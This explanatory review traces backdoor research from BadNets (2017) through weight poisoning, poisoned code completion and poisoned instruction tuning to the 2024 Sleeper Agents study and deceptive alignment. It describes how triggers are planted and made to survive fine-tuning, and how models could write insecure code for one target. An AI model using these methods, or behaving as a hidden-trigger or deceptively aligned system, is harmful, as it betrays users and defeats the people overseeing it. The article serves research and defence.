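# The 2024 sleeper agents study and the earlier research on backdoors in machine learning

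## What a backdoor is, and what the dispute is about

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine learning model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, at first in image classifiers and later in language models. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", which reported that language models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue continued to do so after standard safety training. They presented the result as evidence about two dangers: an attacker who tampers with a model, and an AI system that learns in ordinary training to deceive the people who train it. Backdoor researchers already knew the first danger well, while concern about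 the second came from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The dispute is over whether the study turned backdoor research toward deceptive AI or only renamed existing findings.

### A model with a trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small language models trained to name capital cities. Users often include a guess in their question ("What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito"), and the models learned to give the correct answer, Lima, regardless. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's guess, right or wrong. The finished model still corrects a user who guesses Quito, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees that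 the capital is Quito.

The phrase is the *trigger*, the cue that switches the hidden behaviour on. A trigger can also be a rare word, a stated year or a sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a sticker to make a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for NIST, the US standards institute, that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise users would set it off by accident and grow suspicious.

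*Data poisoning* means planting a behaviour by adding chosen examples to the data a model learns from. The poisoned fraction, M/N when M of the N training examples are poisoned, is usually small. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) separates dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker also changes the correct answer (as in the capital-city model), from clean-label attacks, in which the answers stay correct. An attacker who controls the model can instead alter the training process or the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning.

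Two figures describe a backdoored model, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives them as simple ratios:

- attack success rate = inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the hidden behaviour ÷ all inputs with the trigger
- clean accuracy = inputs without the trigger that the model gets right ÷ all inputs without the trigger

In Khilar's example, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor. Researchers decide for themselves what counts as a successful attack. For the capital-city model, an attack succeeds when the model agrees with a wrong guess. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, where the trigger is meant to make the model answer harmful requests, any answer other than a refusal counts, even if it is useless to the attacker. Two papers can therefore report the same 90% success rate for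 attacks that do quite different amounts of harm.

Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because customers check it. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who outsources training, tests the returned model on held-out data and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set target. The backdoored model passes because the test data doesn't contain the trigger. The customer would have to know or guess the trigger to measure the attack success rate.

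### What further training leaves behind

Many buyers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. *Persistence* is how much of the attack success rate remains after further training that never includes the trigger. An invented example shows why this amount matters. Two buyers each download a backdoored model, one A and the other B, and retrain it on clean examples.

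| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, before and after retraining | 88% | 88% |
| Attack success rate before retraining | 99% | 99% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 60% | 2% |
| Share of the original rate that remains | about 61% | about 2% |
| Chance that at least one of three triggered requests works | about 94% | about 6% |

Retraining has given the buyer of model A very little protection. An attacker who can send the trigger a few times will almost certainly succeed (the last row treats the tries as independent) and can choose when to attack. With model B, the attacker needs 35 tries for a better than even chance, and that many odd requests might be noticed in a log. If a model that never had a backdoor makes the same mistake on 2% of the same inputs, there may be nothing left of the backdoor in model B. A persistence figure therefore means little without a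 clean model for comparison.

If the trigger is a stated year, no attacker has to send it, because once that year arrives it can appear in everyone's requests. A 2% failure rate over a million of those requests is 20,000 failures. Neither buyer can tell which model they own, because the only figure they can measure is 88% for both models.

Whether a backdoor persists also depends on the kind of further training. After its first training, on a huge body of text, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction tuning* trains it on examples of instructions and good responses so that it does what a user asks. This training is meant to make the model useful, and any fading of a backdoor is a by-product.

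*Safety training* aims to make the model helpful and harmless. Evan Hubinger, the study's lead author, described the usual methods in an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. With supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. With reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a second model (the preference model) scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method trains directly against the hidden behaviour if the trigger never comes up, so whether the behaviour fades depends on how far the training carries over to inputs it did not include. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), that about half the people he spoke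 to thought training without the trigger would obviously change nothing, while the other half expected safety training to carry over to the triggered case.

In *adversarial training*, testers who do not know the trigger search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and developers then train the model not to respond to those prompts that way. Developers hope the model will also behave well on the prompts that testers missed. (In work on images, the term usually means training on slightly altered pictures.)

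Whether a backdoor survives training depends on the backdoor and the kind of training. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that later fine-tuning can easily erase some backdoors that attackers plant by fine-tuning on poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues report that other backdoors persist through a user's own fine-tuning or through added safety training.

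### Two threats under one name

Security researchers were using the phrase "sleeper agent" before 2024. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) gave the name to a data-poisoning attack on image classifiers in which the trigger never appears in the training data. In that attack, an outsider who knows the trigger plants the behaviour and expects to benefit from it.

In The Inside View, Hubinger explains this threat using the example of a model that someone downloads from the internet without knowing its full history. A person with a grudge against a company or government could have trained the model to write exploitable code whenever that organisation uses it. Hubinger calls this threat "model poisoning", and he uses the term more broadly than NIST does because he includes tampering with the training data. He thought this kind of attack was a definite concern but unlikely to be an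 existential risk.

The other threat, *deceptive alignment*, doesn't involve an outsider. It is the hypothesised case of a model that behaves well in training because it reasons that this will let it pursue another goal later. Hubinger and his co-authors had described the idea in an earlier theoretical paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization". He compares it to a high-stakes niceness exam, which some candidates pass because they are nice and others because they know what a nice person would answer. Training likewise rewards a model's answers regardless of the reason behind them. When the study appeared, it was an open question how likely a model was to end up this way. Hubinger described the evidence as suggestive but very weak, and said the study addressed only what would happen if such a model existed.

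*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, draws a parallel between the two threats. A model that is safe throughout corresponds to the original, untampered model, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one. The backdoor's trigger, such as a phrase or a sticker, corresponds to a "defection trigger", which is any clue that the model has left its training environment. In both cases, the good and bad models look almost alike on ordinary inputs. According to ARC, the main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptively aligned model, with no adversary involved.

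That difference changes what a defender can do. Against an outsider, Vassilev and colleagues list measures such as filtering poisoned examples out of the data and publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a downloader verify that nobody has swapped the files. These measures don't help if the data were clean and the fault arose from training itself. Retraining from scratch may not help either, because, as ARC observes, the new training run may go wrong in the same way. But unlike the buyer of a downloaded model, the developer of a deceptively aligned model can inspect the whole training process. NIST's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component, and to build the application around it so that bad outputs can do little damage, applies in both cases.

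The trigger also differs, because an attacker chooses a fixed phrase, while a deceptively aligned model would have to work out from its circumstances whether it was safe to misbehave. Its "trigger" could be any number of things, including some that nobody has thought of. Deleting the known phrase from the inputs would keep the capital-city model's backdoor from activating, but there is no obvious equivalent for a deceptively aligned model.

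The 2024 study connected the two threats by using a *model organism*, a model deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it and its remedies. The comparison is with laboratory mice, which biologists infect to test treatments. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so each of their sleeper agents came about in the same way as a model backdoored by an outsider. Some variants also learned to write out reasoning about fooling their trainers, and Hubinger told AXRP that these were closer to deceptive alignment. He said in the same interview that the two threats are "certainly not the same thing", and that results in mice do not always carry over to humans.

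### Three questions in one

The question of whether the study repackaged old work or redirected it combines separate questions about results, threats and what researchers work on. These can have different answers.

The question about results is whether the 2024 experiments found something that earlier experiments had not. Hubinger said in The Inside View that the important finding was that standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour, and that he found it uninteresting that a model could be trained to act deceptively in the first place. The fair comparison is therefore with earlier measurements of persistence, taken on models and kinds of training as close as possible to those of 2024. An older paper in which a backdoor survived fine-tuning on a new task shows that persistence in general was known, but not that anybody had tried reinforcement learning or adversarial training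 on a large chatbot.

The malicious outsider and the deceptively aligned model were both familiar threats by January 2024, but one can still argue about whether a planted trigger is a fair stand-in for deception that nobody planted. If it is, the study brought experimental evidence to a mostly theoretical subject; otherwise, it was a study of backdoors, however its introduction framed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz leaned toward the sceptical side in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, where he saw little in the experiments that was specific to deception rather than common to any undesired behaviour.

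The last question is about researchers, and "redirected" needs evidence that their work changed. The best evidence would be people or groups who worked on backdoors before 2024 and afterwards ran experiments that make sense only if nobody planted the behaviour, such as testing whether a detector built on planted triggers also catches deception that arose in training. Evidence could also come from organisers of a detection contest changing the task they set, or from researchers citing the study as the reason for a design choice. "Repackaged" would describe work with the same attacker, the same sort of trigger and the same two ratios as in 2019, where deceptive AI appears in the opening paragraph but not in the method. Citation counts cannot separate these cases, because a paper that borrows the study's design and a paper that mentions it in passing each add one citation.

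Two other developments could be mistaken for redirection. First, alignment researchers may have adopted the tools of backdoor research, which changes alignment research but not security research. Second, some of the change would have happened without the study. Chatbots were widely used by the end of 2022, which gave security researchers enough reason to move from studying road signs to studying text, and a paper that appeared in the spring of 2024 may well have been under way before the study came out.

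## From BadNets to code completion: backdoors that survived retraining, 2017 to 2021

Researchers tested whether backdoors survive retraining almost as soon as they began planting them. The *BadNets* paper of 2017, best known for the sticker on the stop sign, also includes an experiment in which a user downloads the backdoored network and retrains it for another country's signs. Over the next four years, other groups ran similar experiments with faces, irises, film reviews and computer code. Some backdoors survived intact and others disappeared after a few minutes of ordinary training, so the results are more mixed than the usual summary that backdoors survive fine-tuning.

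### Renting out the training

Gu and colleagues started from the cost of training neural networks. Image recognition in 2017 relied on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine them into shapes. Training such a network could take weeks on many processors, so customers outsourced it. The price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before that year's deadline for the largest machine-learning conference.

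In the BadNets scenario, the customer specifies the number and size of the network's layers, and a trainer returns the weights. Because the customer fixes this design, an attacker cannot add a separate module to detect the trigger, so the same weights must produce both the normal and the hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues found that training on poisoned data was enough to achieve this.

The simplest experiment in BadNets used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that is dark in every genuine image. The researchers trained 90 networks with the single-pixel trigger, one for each way of misreading one digit as another, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images in each network. In another version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, and it worked more than 99%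 of the time. That network got 0.48% of clean images wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.50% for a network without a backdoor.

The street-sign experiment used a larger network that finds and classifies US signs in photographs taken from a car. It had three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), and the triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With a trigger present, the three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

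In another version, the trigger made the network choose a wrong class at random. Accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the yellow square. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in this network's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

### From US signs to Swedish ones

Many users download a trained network instead of outsourcing the training, then adapt it to a related task. This is called transfer learning. One common method is to freeze the convolutional layers, which detect edges and shapes useful for any picture, and retrain only the last few layers, which use those shapes to classify the image. Gu and colleagues did this with their backdoored US network. They replaced its three US sign classes with five Swedish ones and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

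The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A US network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, a drop of 2.5 points. The neurons that had fired at the trigger in the backdoored US network also fired at it in the Swedish one, so the backdoor had survived retraining.

It had also lost most of its force. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, later scored attacks that aim only to cause mistakes with this formula:

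attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy with the trigger ÷ clean accuracy)

On that measure, the attack success rate is 98.5% for the US network that chose wrong classes at random and 17.8% for the Swedish network. The Swedish network without a backdoor would score 3.4%. This comparison assumes that the random-error network was the one retrained, as the paper's comparison of the neurons implies. The rate probably fell because the backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images, so the new final layers never learned how to use their signal. The signal therefore caused some errors but did not favor any particular wrong answer.

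The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop in accuracy, 25%, from a strengthened attack in which the attacker amplifies the backdoor neurons before releasing the US network. At the setting that produced this figure, the Swedish network scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger, about 25 points below the network without the backdoor on the same kind of image. At the strongest setting, accuracy with the trigger was 30.8%, but clean accuracy was down to 59.4%, and a user with a basis for comparison might well have rejected the network.

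Users at the time had few ways to tell where a network came from. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks, which listed 39 models. One widely used model had a published hash that did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 models had no hash.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

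Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, studied how to defend against backdoors. They rebuilt three published attacks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a speech network classified a spoken digit as the next one up when a certain noise was added, and a traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it on them. They then fine-tuned each network, as a defender might, on clean examples of the same task. This retraining was gentler than in the Swedish experiment, because it continued from the existing weights without restarting any layers from scratch.

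Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for the face backdoor, from 77% to 43.5% for the speech backdoor, and only from 99.1% to 92.1% for the sign backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed at 97.8% for faces and 99% for speech, and rose slightly for signs, from 84.9% to 85.7%, so a defender could not have used it to tell which network's backdoor had been removed.

Liu and colleagues explained the failures by the way training updates a network. Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes on the result only if it is positive:

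output = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. If *w*·*x* + *b* is well below zero for some image, a small change in *w* leaves the neuron's output at zero, so training on that image doesn't change *w*. If a backdoor neuron stays dormant on every clean image, its weights therefore stay the same however long the user trains on clean images.

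This explanation fits the sign network best. The face network also had clearly visible backdoor neurons that stayed dormant on clean images, but its backdoor disappeared. Dormancy therefore makes it possible for a backdoor to survive retraining but doesn't guarantee it. Retraining can still shift the weights of neighbouring neurons and later layers, which may be enough to break the link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

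If a backdoor depends on dormant neurons, a defender can delete those neurons. Liu and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active on clean data, and stopped once accuracy had dropped by about 4%. Attack success fell to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for signs. But an attacker who expects this defense can train the backdoor into the neurons that clean images use. When the face attack was built this way, pruning did not disable the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

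Moving the backdoor into busy neurons exposes it to fine-tuning, since clean images now affect those weights. Fine-tuning cut this version of the sign backdoor from 89.9% to 41.9%, much more than it cut the ordinary version, though the speech backdoor fell only from 78% to 52%. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two treatments in "fine-pruning", which deletes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes what is left. It brought the ordinary backdoors down to 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 28.8% for signs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

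"Fine-Pruning" (2018) judged fine-tuning alone unreliable because the attacker moves first. An attacker who knows that the buyer will only fine-tune can use an ordinary backdoor and leave it in neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The paper modelled this as a game for a speech-recognition network, scoring the defender by clean accuracy minus attack success. Fine-pruning scored 0.968 and 0.986 against the two kinds of attack, while fine-tuning alone scored 0.555 and 0.468.

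All of their networks were convolutional, and they warned that the defence might not work on other designs, such as those that process language. They also pointed out that fine-tuning continues training from a starting point that the attacker chose, so a clever attacker might find one from which clean training never removes the backdoor. Adding enough random noise to the weights first would remove it, because at the extreme the defender would be training from scratch, but they left open how much noise that would take.

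### Backdoors below the retrained layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, considered ordinary backdoors less durable than Gu and colleagues had. They argued that transfer learning would completely disrupt a backdoor planted in a shared "teacher" network. One reason is that the user replaces the network's list of possible answers. Suppose an attacker wants a company's door camera to identify strangers as a particular employee, and the company plans to adapt a network that recognises celebrities. The employee isn't one of those celebrities, so the original network has no answer for the backdoor to target.

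Their "latent backdoor" gets round this by tying the trigger to a pattern inside the network. Write *F*ₖ(*x*) for the output of layer *k* when the input is image *x*. The attacker alters the teacher so that, for any image *x*,

*F*ₖ(*x* with the trigger) ≈ *F*ₖ(the target's face)

The layers above *k* receive only this output, so whatever the user later trains them to do with the employee's face, they will also do with any image that carries the trigger. The user unknowingly completes the backdoor by adding the employee to the list. This works only if layers 1 to *k* stay as the attacker left them, which was a reasonable assumption in 2019, when tutorials from Google and Facebook advised users to retrain only the last layer. An attacker could give the same advice when releasing the teacher.

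Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks. They adapted a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 to recognize 5 to 9, and a German traffic sign network to recognize US signs. They adapted one copy of a celebrity face network to recognize 65 other public figures and another to recognize irises. In each case, they retrained the last one or two layers on clean data. The adapted networks still classified images with the trigger as the target 96.6% of the time for digits and 100% of the time for the other three tasks. For digits, signs and irises, accuracy on clean images was within two percentage points of that of networks adapted from a teacher without a backdoor. For faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, but a user without such a teacher for comparison would not have noticed the drop.

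These results include no success rate from before retraining because the target is not among the teacher's possible answers. For the same reason, nobody could find the backdoor by testing the teacher's answers. The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures of the target came from elsewhere, succeeding 100% of the time with phone photographs of stop signs and 99.8% with pictures of politicians from a web search. With a single picture of the target, average success ranged from 46.6% for the small digit network to 92.4% for the large face network. Yao and colleagues attributed the gap to the greater freedom that a large network gives the attacker.

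The same paper contains some of the clearest evidence from these years that retraining can remove a backdoor. The face network had 16 layers, and the backdoor was at layer 14. When the user retrained any layer before the 14th, attack success dropped to 0%. But people use transfer learning when they have few images, and retraining many layers on few images lowers clean accuracy. The user also doesn't know which layer the attacker chose. Fine-pruning, which had done well against the attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests, was impractical here because clean accuracy had fallen below 11.5% by the end.

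The latent backdoor survived transfer learning because it lay in layers that the training did not change. The Swedish sign network was similar, since its convolutional layers were also frozen. When Yao and colleagues let the user's training change all 16 layers of the face network, the backdoor disappeared. Attackers who targeted language models needed backdoors that could survive this fuller retraining, because users usually fine-tuned every weight.

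### Language models and full fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, ran that test on BERT, a language model that people downloaded and fine-tuned to sort text into categories. The user fine-tuned all of the weights on clean data to judge whether film reviews were positive, detect toxic language or detect spam. The triggers were short, rare strings of letters. An attack succeeded if the trigger made the model classify a negative review as positive, a toxic message as harmless or a spam email as genuine.

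They also wrote down when fine-tuning erases a backdoor. Let *L*ₚ be the attacker's loss, which is low when triggered texts get the answer the attacker wants, and let *L*₍FT₎ be the user's loss on the clean task. One step of the user's training, with learning rate η (the size of the step), changes the attacker's loss by approximately

Δ*L*ₚ ≈ −η ∇*L*ₚ · ∇*L*₍FT₎

Each ∇ is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The product is positive when the attacker and the user would change the weights in similar ways, and each step of the user's training then strengthens the backdoor. When the product is negative, each step weakens the backdoor, and when it is zero, the backdoor stays roughly as it was. For example, the product is zero for the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues described, because the user's loss doesn't depend on those neurons'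 weights.

Kurita and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Their attack penalises weights for which the gradients of the backdoor loss and the fine-tuning loss have a negative inner product, so that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor less. It also uses rare words as triggers, because fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that seldom appears in the user's data. They compared this backdoor with a plain one, made by training on poisoned data as in *BadNets*, without accounting for later fine-tuning.

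After fine-tuning, the prepared backdoor worked on 100% of negative film reviews. The model classified 92.3% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model, which the trigger words fooled 4.2% of the time. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time on toxic language, where the model's F1 score on clean text, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 79.3, compared with 80.2 for the unpoisoned model. On spam, the attack worked 57.8% of the time. The researchers suggested that this was perhaps because spam is full of obvious clues that outweigh a trigger word.

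In all of these tests, the attacker had the user's own training data. When the attacker used reviews from other websites instead, the prepared backdoor still worked 100% of the time on film reviews. Triggers could also be real words. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, the model classified every triggered negative review as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews was 92%. A company could in principle use such a model to make negative reviews of itself count as positive.

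The plain backdoor matters just as much for the history of persistence, because nobody had designed it to last. When the attacker had the user's data, the backdoor survived full fine-tuning with a success rate of 100% on film reviews and 99.2% on toxic language, while clean scores fell by one or two points. When the attacker used stand-in data for film reviews, the success rate was 100% with two of the three sources and 14.5% with the third. On spam, the backdoor damaged the model too much for any user to have accepted it.

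These results came from standard training settings. Kurita and colleagues then multiplied the learning rate by 2.5 and cut the batch size from 32 examples to 8. On film reviews, the prepared backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 63.1%, and to between 50% and 56% when the attacker had used stand-in data. The plain backdoor fell to 39.5%, and to between 10% and 26% with stand-in data. A model without a backdoor made the same mistakes 6.3% of the time under these settings, so in the worst case for the attacker very little of the backdoor was left. The new settings also lowered that model's clean accuracy by two points. On toxic language, when the attacker had the user's data, the prepared backdoor stayed at 100% and the plain one dropped to 56.7%.

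Kurita and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down can be an effective countermeasure. One possible reason is that the formula is an approximation for small steps, so an attacker who has prepared for small steps has less protection against large ones. Their results also show that a single persistence figure can mean little. The same plain backdoor, in the same model and with the same clean data, scored 100% or 39.5% depending on two settings chosen by the user.

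### Insecure suggestions in code

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Schuster, Song and colleagues moved from models that choose a category to tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They attacked two models trained on public code from 2,800 popular projects. These were a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, and Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its programming software.

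The trigger here was a situation that arose during coding, so the attacker never had to alter the programmer's text. When the programmer was choosing an encryption mode, for example, the poisoned model suggested ECB, an old mode that reveals patterns in data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. Another backdoor made the model suggest an obsolete version of a protocol for secure web connections. In a targeted variant, the model made the bad suggestion only in code from a particular project or developer, which it could identify from features such as a standard comment at the top of each file. This closely resembles Evan Hubinger's 2024 example of a model that sabotages code for one organisation.

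The attack raised the share of cases in which the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was ECB from 0% to 100%, and the share in which it was the obsolete protocol from 2.2% to 93%. In the targeted variant, ECB was the top suggestion 73.6% of the time in the chosen projects and 0.3% of the time elsewhere. Clean accuracy, measured by how often the programmer's real choice was among the model's top five suggestions, fell in most cases from 92.7% to about 92%. The attack worked less consistently on Pythia, which made the obsolete protocol its top suggestion 92.7% of the time but almost never did so with ECB.

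An attacker without access to the model could get similar results by placing poisoned files in public projects. ECB was still the GPT-2 model's top suggestion 100% of the time, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, the targeted variant also affected projects outside the target, where ECB was the top suggestion in 22% of cases, compared with 49.5% in the chosen projects.

Fine-pruning was the only later training that Schuster and colleagues tested, so their paper has no figure for fine-tuning alone. They deleted the least active 80% of the neurons in the model's last layer and then fine-tuned on clean code. In the GPT-2 model that the attacker had altered directly, the rate at which ECB was the top suggestion fell from 100% to 0%, and the rate for the obsolete protocol fell from 93% to 0.1%. In Pythia, the rate for the obsolete protocol fell from 92.7% to 37.7%.

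In their abstract, Schuster and colleagues nevertheless call existing defences largely ineffective. They objected to fine-pruning because it reduced clean accuracy, by up to 2.3 points for GPT-2 and nearly 7 for Pythia. Even 2.3 points is about three times the average loss from the attack on GPT-2, and a tool that suggests code is only useful if its suggestions are good. The objection is reasonable for a company selling such a tool, but it does not show that the backdoor persisted after fine-pruning. The earlier papers had found backdoors that lasted, whereas this one mainly showed that a language model could learn to write insecure code in situations that arise naturally.

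### What was known by 2021

The main results, for and against survival, are in the table below. A dash means that the main results include no such figure.

| Study and task | Later training on clean data | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, signs | Last three layers, from scratch, new country | 98.5% | 17.8% | 74.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, faces | Fine-tuning, same task | 100% | 0% | 97.8% |
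| Liu and colleagues, speech | Fine-tuning, same task | 77% | 43.5% | 99.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, signs | Fine-tuning, same task | 99.1% | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, faces | Last two layers, new people | None (no such class) | 100% | 91.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, faces | Any layer before the 14th as well | None (no such class) | 0% | Lower with each added layer |
| Kurita and colleagues, reviews, plain backdoor | All weights, standard settings | – | 100% | 91.5% |
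| Kurita and colleagues, reviews, plain backdoor | All weights, larger steps | – | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| Kurita and colleagues, reviews, prepared backdoor | All weights, larger steps | – | 63.1% | 90.7% |
| Schuster and colleagues, code, GPT-2 | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 93% | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| Schuster and colleagues, code, Pythia | Pruning, then fine-tuning | 92.7% | 37.7% | 82.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because "success" means lost accuracy for the sign networks, one particular wrong answer for the faces and reviews, and the top suggestion for code. The first row also comes from applying Liu and colleagues' formula to Gu and colleagues' figures. Still, the table shows that by 2020 there was published evidence that a language model could keep a backdoor at full strength after a user fine-tuned every weight, even when the attacker had done nothing to make it last. Persistence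 alone was therefore not a new finding in 2024.

These papers established that an owner can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, because clean accuracy looks much the same whether or not the fine-tuning has worked. They did not show that backdoors usually persist. Every paper except *BadNets* includes at least one case in which further training cut attack success by more than half or to zero, and in *BadNets* most of the effect was gone after retraining.

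The models were small and their tasks narrow. The GPT-2 in the code experiments belongs to a family that starts at a little over 100 million parameters, and the other networks chose from a list of answers. None of the models held a conversation, followed instructions or wrote out reasoning before answering. They were too few and too different to show whether backdoors survive retraining better in larger models. Yao and colleagues' observation about large networks concerned how easily an attacker with one picture could plant a backdoor, not how long it would last. Research on models that follow instructions came in 2023, with work on poisoned instruction data.

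The kind of training also differed. In all five papers, the user trained the network on examples with fixed correct answers, either to teach it a new task or to refresh an old one. None of this training was meant to remove a type of behaviour from the model, whereas feedback training is meant to do so by favouring harmless answers of every kind. In terms of Kurita and colleagues' formula, feedback training might push against a harmful hidden behaviour even when the trigger is absent, or it might leave the relevant weights unchanged, and none of these experiments could have shown which.

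None of these defenders tried red-teaming either, the search for bad behaviour that adversarial training starts from. The closest method at the time was to try to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself. When Yao and colleagues did this on a latent backdoor, they got a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. No one yet knew how a model with a backdoor would respond to training on an incorrect trigger like this.

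## Poisoned instructions and poisoned feedback, 2023

The backdoored language models of 2020 and 2021 each did one job, such as judging film reviews or completing code. Instruction-tuned models such as ChatGPT do many jobs, including some that their training never covered, because they have learned to follow instructions in general. In 2023, several research groups tested whether a backdoor would spread to new tasks in the same way, and it often did. Attackers also had more chances to plant a backdoor, because developers were collecting training data from many people they didn't know.

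### Data from strangers

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes where developers got the instructions they used to train language models. Google trained FLAN-PaLM on more than a thousand public datasets, OpenAI used prompts that customers had typed into its website, and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions accepted submissions from anyone. An attacker could submit poisoned examples like any other contributor, and a single poisoned model could affect everyone who used it.

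A few bad examples also have more effect in instruction tuning than in a model's first training. Shu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* that the first training often uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while some developers got good results from instruction tuning on about 10,000 conversations.

Training on human feedback added another group of contributors, the annotators who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The preference model learns from their choices which answers to score highly, so an annotator who picks dishonestly can influence what the chatbot learns without writing any of its answers.

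### Changed judgements and broken outputs

Wan and colleagues used the name "James Bond" as a stand-in for any name an attacker might care about, such as a politician's. Ordinary users type such names themselves, unlike the rare strings of letters that Kurita and colleagues mostly used. The models belonged to the Tk-Instruct family and had between 770 million and 11 billion parameters (weights). The attacker could add training examples but could not see or change the model.

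In one setting, the attacker wanted the model to judge any text that mentioned James Bond as positive, however hostile the text was. The researchers trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five about sentiment and five about toxic language. They put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of these datasets. Then they inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other tasks, including product reviews, tweets and poems, and counted how often the models called them positive or harmless.

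With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the texts. The highest error rates for this model and the 11-billion-parameter one were close to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. These poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a person checking the data might notice. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled poisoned examples, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Other phrases worked too, even "this talentless actor", which the poisoned model learned to treat as a sign of a positive text.

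In the other, more ambitious setting, the attacker wanted the trigger to ruin the model's output on any task. Wan and colleagues trained the model on 756 tasks, poisoned up to 72 of them with 5 to 20 examples each, and tested it on 119 held-out tasks, which it had never trained on. (They write that accuracy fell on "hundreds" of held-out tasks, but they list 119 in their set-up.) They scored each output out of 100 by how well it matched a reference answer.

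In the more effective version of the attack, inserting the trigger lowered the poisoned model's score by 39.3 points on average. On the task of rewriting questions, the score fell by almost 70 points. A model without a backdoor lost 8.1 points, partly because a new name in the text can make the reference answer wrong. The poisoned model's answers to triggered inputs averaged two characters, compared with about 27 for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean model 46.2.

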